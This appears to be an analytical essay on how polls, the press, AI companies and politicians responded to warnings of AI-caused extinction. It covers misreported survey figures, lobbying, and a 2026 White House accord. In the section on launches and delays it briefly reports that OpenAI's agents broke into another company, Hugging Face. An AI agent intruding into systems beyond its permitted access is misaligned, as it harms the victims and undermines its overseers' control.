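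The September polls can't replace an experiment, since they had no comparison group that hadn't heard the news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. But when pollsters repeated earlier questions, the answers hardly changed. The share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which could be chance in a poll of that size. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Both questions were about AI in general, so fear of extinction may have risen more than these answers show.

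## The press, the companies and the politicians

Few voters have read Bostrom or met an AI researcher, so most of what they know about the warnings comes from the news. Little of that coverage is about extinction. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the 16,312 articles that described some harm and to sort the harms into categories.

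| Kind of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal, such as privacy violations and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as sexual images and abuse | 8.3% |
| Existential, including loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk, less than 3% of everything the researchers collected. The model made a fair number of mistakes. In each of these categories, it found at least 70% of the cases that human readers had found in a sample, but it also put some harms in the wrong category. Even if it missed 30% of the existential cases and wrongly flagged none, the share would rise only from 7% to about 10%.

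In Spain the share looks much higher. García-Orosa, González-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in the public debate*, looked for the word "risk" in 2,705 texts published by six Spanish news outlets in the year after ChatGPT's release. They found 547 statements that named who or what was in danger, and the largest group, 28%, concerned "civilisation and humanity". But that group also includes statements about autonomous weapons, espionage and disinformation campaigns. Its 152 statements came from at most 152 texts, or under 6% of the total.

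Before ChatGPT, the leading American papers hardly mentioned the idea that AI might threaten humanity. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) studied 208 articles on AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity, and only five mentioned massive job losses. More than half discussed AI's shortcomings, and articles that expressed disappointment outnumbered those that made grand promises.

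Right-leaning outlets report somewhat more on existential risk than left-leaning ones (9.1% versus 6.8% in the 27-country sample). In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers looked more closely at American outlets. When right-leaning outlets wrote about unsafe AI systems, they tended to describe extinction or loss of control, while left-leaning ones described chatbots with weak guardrails. The paper gives examples of this difference but doesn't measure how often it occurs. Readers don't seem to share this pattern, since Democrats were more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of extinction in October's Ipsos poll.

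Researchers disagree about whether press coverage of AI is too positive. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a review of earlier studies, concludes that coverage is generally positive and led by industry. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, based on one newspaper each from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023, describes a more critical press. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that North American coverage leans towards cautionary tales, and attributes this partly to journalistic habits there.

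### Who gets quoted

The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* found that about a third of the sources in British coverage of AI in 2018 came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products or announcements, and 12% mentioned Elon Musk.

The choice of sources goes with a large difference in tone. Vicsek and colleagues sorted their articles by whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion:

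| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This doesn't prove that the sources changed the tone. A reporter who covers a product launch will call the people who made the product, and one who investigates a biased algorithm will call its critics, so the subject may determine both the sources and the tone. Tone also varied by newspaper. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in the New York Times stressed the costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

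In the Spanish sample, companies made up 21.5% of the voices on AI risk, academics 15.9% and nonprofits 3.8%. Company voices peaked in May 2023, when the heads of the leading laboratories signed the extinction statement. García-Orosa and colleagues suggest that some company representatives may be promoting existential risks to avoid regulation. Their evidence is mostly accusations by critics quoted in the articles, which shows that the accusation was common in Spain but not that it was true.

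Journalists can also influence readers by how they introduce a source. According to Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*, the "experts" whom the New York Times quotes on what AI can do usually work in the industry, while academics and campaigners tend to appear as sceptics or contrarians. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* argues that reporters rarely mention the billionaires who funded many of the groups warning about existential risk. Readers could reasonably want to know both who employs a source and who funds them.

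Anthropic's warnings about AI did not bring it much publicity in 2025. *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, by the media-measurement company Carma, reports that Anthropic received 4% of the coverage of AI companies in a sample of 12,000 articles, while OpenAI received 22%. Among AI leaders, Sam Altman received 33% and Dario Amodei 4%. But a reputation for caution may have helped Anthropic sell to nervous businesses. Reuters reported in August 2026 that the company's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion.

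### How 5% became a headline

The 2023 AI Impacts survey produced the best-known number in the dispute, and people left something out almost every time they repeated it. The paper's abstract reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, but it doesn't give the 5% median.

On 4 January 2024 AI Impacts summarised the result on X, in a post that DailyAI reproduced. The post gave a median of "5% or more" for "human extinction or similar" and said that about a third to a half of respondents gave "over 10%". It made clear that the figure was a median and covered more than extinction, which were the two most important qualifications. But the post changed "at least 10%" to "over 10%", which excludes the many people who answer exactly 10%.

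Journalists then dropped the qualifications. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) called 5% the experts' "average estimate" of the chance of extinction. Most readers would take that to be the mean, which was about 16%. The article also left out the permanent disempowerment of humanity, which the survey had put alongside extinction.

Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* presented thousands of conflicting answers as a single opinion. Its opening sentence added a cause, giving a 5% chance that AI would "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity". AI Impacts had asked about loss of control in a separate question, and the median answer was 10%.

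So the press made the result sound more certain and more deadly than it was, but it didn't seek out the most frightening number. Editors could have used 10% or 16% instead.

Scientific American's headline, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, is also misleading, because it states as fact what the article reports as the view of some researchers. The article correctly says that half of respondents gave 5% or more. It quotes Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part in the survey and regretted it. He thinks vague talk of extinction works as a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face, who ignored her invitation, objects that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

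### Did extinction crowd out other worries?

Van Erven's claim about a smokescreen restates the distraction hypothesis. The University of Zurich experiments tested whether that hypothesis holds for readers' worries, but the evidence on laws, money and attention is only observational.

Much of the data comes from 2023, when the subject first became prominent. President Biden's executive order on AI that October covered bias, fraud, privacy and displaced workers as well as dangerous models. Members of Congress introduced bills on election deepfakes, workers' rights and content labels. Britain's AI Safety Summit in November is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four sessions on risk dealt with catastrophic dangers. The organisers said other bodies were already handling bias and misinformation.

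The summit is also one of the few cases where the influence is easy to document. When the extinction statement came out in May, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". Five months later his government held the international summit, which was largely about the danger named in the statement. That doesn't show that Britain did less about bias than it would have otherwise.

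President Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025, removing its provisions on both present and catastrophic harms.

Google searches for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" rose after the spring of 2023. Late that year, an analyst who works in AI governance and admits to leaning towards the safety advocates tried to separate the effect of extinction talk from the general excitement about AI. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The method assumes that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which the analyst concedes isn't true. Prominent critics of extinction talk, such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, also gained Twitter followers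 faster than before.

Funding also held up. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Its yearly support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Timnit Gebru founded, grew by about 65% between its 2021 and 2023 grants. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so both increases are weak evidence about the effect of a debate that started in spring 2023.

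Later studies of the press support the same conclusion, but the overall growth in AI coverage makes their results hard to interpret. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) finds that Swedish articles about short-term risks increased more than articles about long-term ones after ChatGPT's release. According to *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024), total coverage grew so much that almost any topic connected with AI would have gained space. If articles about bias double while articles about AI increase tenfold, bias gets more coverage than before but a much smaller share of the total, and both sides could cite that as proof.

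Nobody seems to have repeated the search and funding comparisons for 2026. Regulation has since loosened in some ways and tightened in others. The National Law Review reported in July that the European Union had postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or later. The same package bans AI-generated intimate imagery from December 2026. Companies had complained for years about the cost of the high-risk duties, and a critic who blamed the delay on extinction talk would also have to explain the ban.

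### Warnings, launches and delays

AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. It notes that Meta and YouTube still argue this way in court when accused of making addictive products. On existential risk, AI executives do the opposite and insist that the danger is real. This contrast is suspicious because companies can already be sued over harms such as teenage addiction, but not over an extinction that hasn't happened.

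The timing of some warnings also looks commercial. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased Astra model had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level, and two days later it began releasing the model. By the end of the month, according to Reuters, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March.

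Companies finish their safety tests just before they release a model, so honest warnings would also cluster around launches. AI companies also make news so often that many warnings will coincide with it by chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that a company has a launch, a funding round or financial results in 30 weeks of the year. About 58% of warnings issued on random dates would then fall in one of those weeks. To show that a company times its warnings to sell things, a critic would need to find more overlap than chance would produce, or direct evidence such as an email planning the timing.

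But AI companies have also delayed or shelved models, which costs money and would be unnecessary if they only wanted to sound dangerous. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped some of the training for its newest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, Axios reported. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mark Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat.

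These delays are good evidence that the companies feared something, though not necessarily extinction. OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company, a senator was investigating, and the Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into the industry. Any firm's lawyers would have advised caution. A delay can also work as advertising, because a product sounds powerful if its makers are afraid to release it. News of OpenAI's $1.4 trillion valuation came a day after news that it had shelved the model, so the decision doesn't seem to have put investors off.

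Anthropic's record is just as hard to interpret. Semafor reported that in February the company dropped its promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. In September Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. A cynic would say he wants credit for caution without giving anything up. He could give the industry's usual defence, that rivals would carry on if Anthropic paused.

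Disclosures to investors are a weak test of whether companies believe their own warnings. Investors can sue if a company misleads them, but the lawyers who write the disclosures list every risk they can think of, so the inclusion of any one risk is little evidence that the company takes it seriously. OpenAI once advised investors in its for-profit arm to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would play after AGI. This warned investors that they might lose everything, but it was also a very grand promise about what the company's technology could do.

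### Lobbying for rules and against them

A company's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than its public statements are. In 2023, while Altman was touring the world to call for AI regulation, Time published documents showing that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI had argued that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 shouldn't automatically count as high-risk, and the version the European Parliament approved didn't treat them that way. Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same, so nobody can say how much OpenAI's request mattered.

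The companies' record in California is more mixed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, which Governor Newsom vetoed. Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It then endorsed a milder bill, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The new law requires developers of the most advanced models to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for it.

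Critics call such laws regulatory capture, meaning that an industry gets the government to write rules that benefit the industry. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and said it was damaging start-ups.

The theory is plausible in general, but the main duties in California's law apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A small start-up has almost nothing to comply with, and the law mostly burdens Anthropic and its largest rivals. A better version of the charge is that large companies support mild laws to prevent strict ones. OpenAI's record fits that charge, but it would also fit a company that thought the strict laws were badly written.

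The companies disagree too much about regulation for one theory of regulatory capture to explain them all. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political group with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who want strict state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side. Even if the industry uses fear of extinction as a sales pitch, part of it is spending heavily to stop politicians from acting on that fear.

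In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. That might mean tougher rules, or replacing dozens of state laws with a single weaker one. OpenAI's motive would be easier to judge from the text of a bill.

### The accord

Trump first responded to the warnings of September 2026 by rejecting guardrails. Axios quoted him saying the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He later said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes". He did not call the danger imaginary in either remark. A person can believe in the danger and still think losing to China would be worse.

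On 29 September, about two weeks after Trump dismissed guardrails, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". That day he also promised never to "stifle" AI.

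Both sides of the argument about hype can cite the accord. Safety advocates can point out that a president who had ridiculed guardrails signed a document about superintelligence, and sceptics can reply that the companies got a White House ceremony and no new legal obligations. Both have a point. But supporters of the capture theory have explained strict rules as a way to crush small rivals and weak rules as a way to avoid strict ones, and if every outcome confirms the theory, the accord can't be evidence for it.

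Some politicians have adopted the advocates' word "superintelligence", which Michael Jordan considers a term from science fiction. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the American side announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reported. In October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force".

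It is harder to tell whether the warnings changed what governments do. Altman and Amodei briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, and the New York City Council heard from AI companies and recently departed employees on 5 October. Neither meeting has led to any laws so far.

The accord is harder to judge. Amodei had proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies 17 days before Trump signed the document, which provides for outside auditors, and Altman had promised to match Amodei's proposal. The resemblance suggests that the idea came from the companies. But an audit is also an obvious thing to offer after a break-in, when federal investigators are involved. Drafts of the accord or testimony from its negotiators would show who suggested the auditors and whether any of the negotiators were thinking about extinction.
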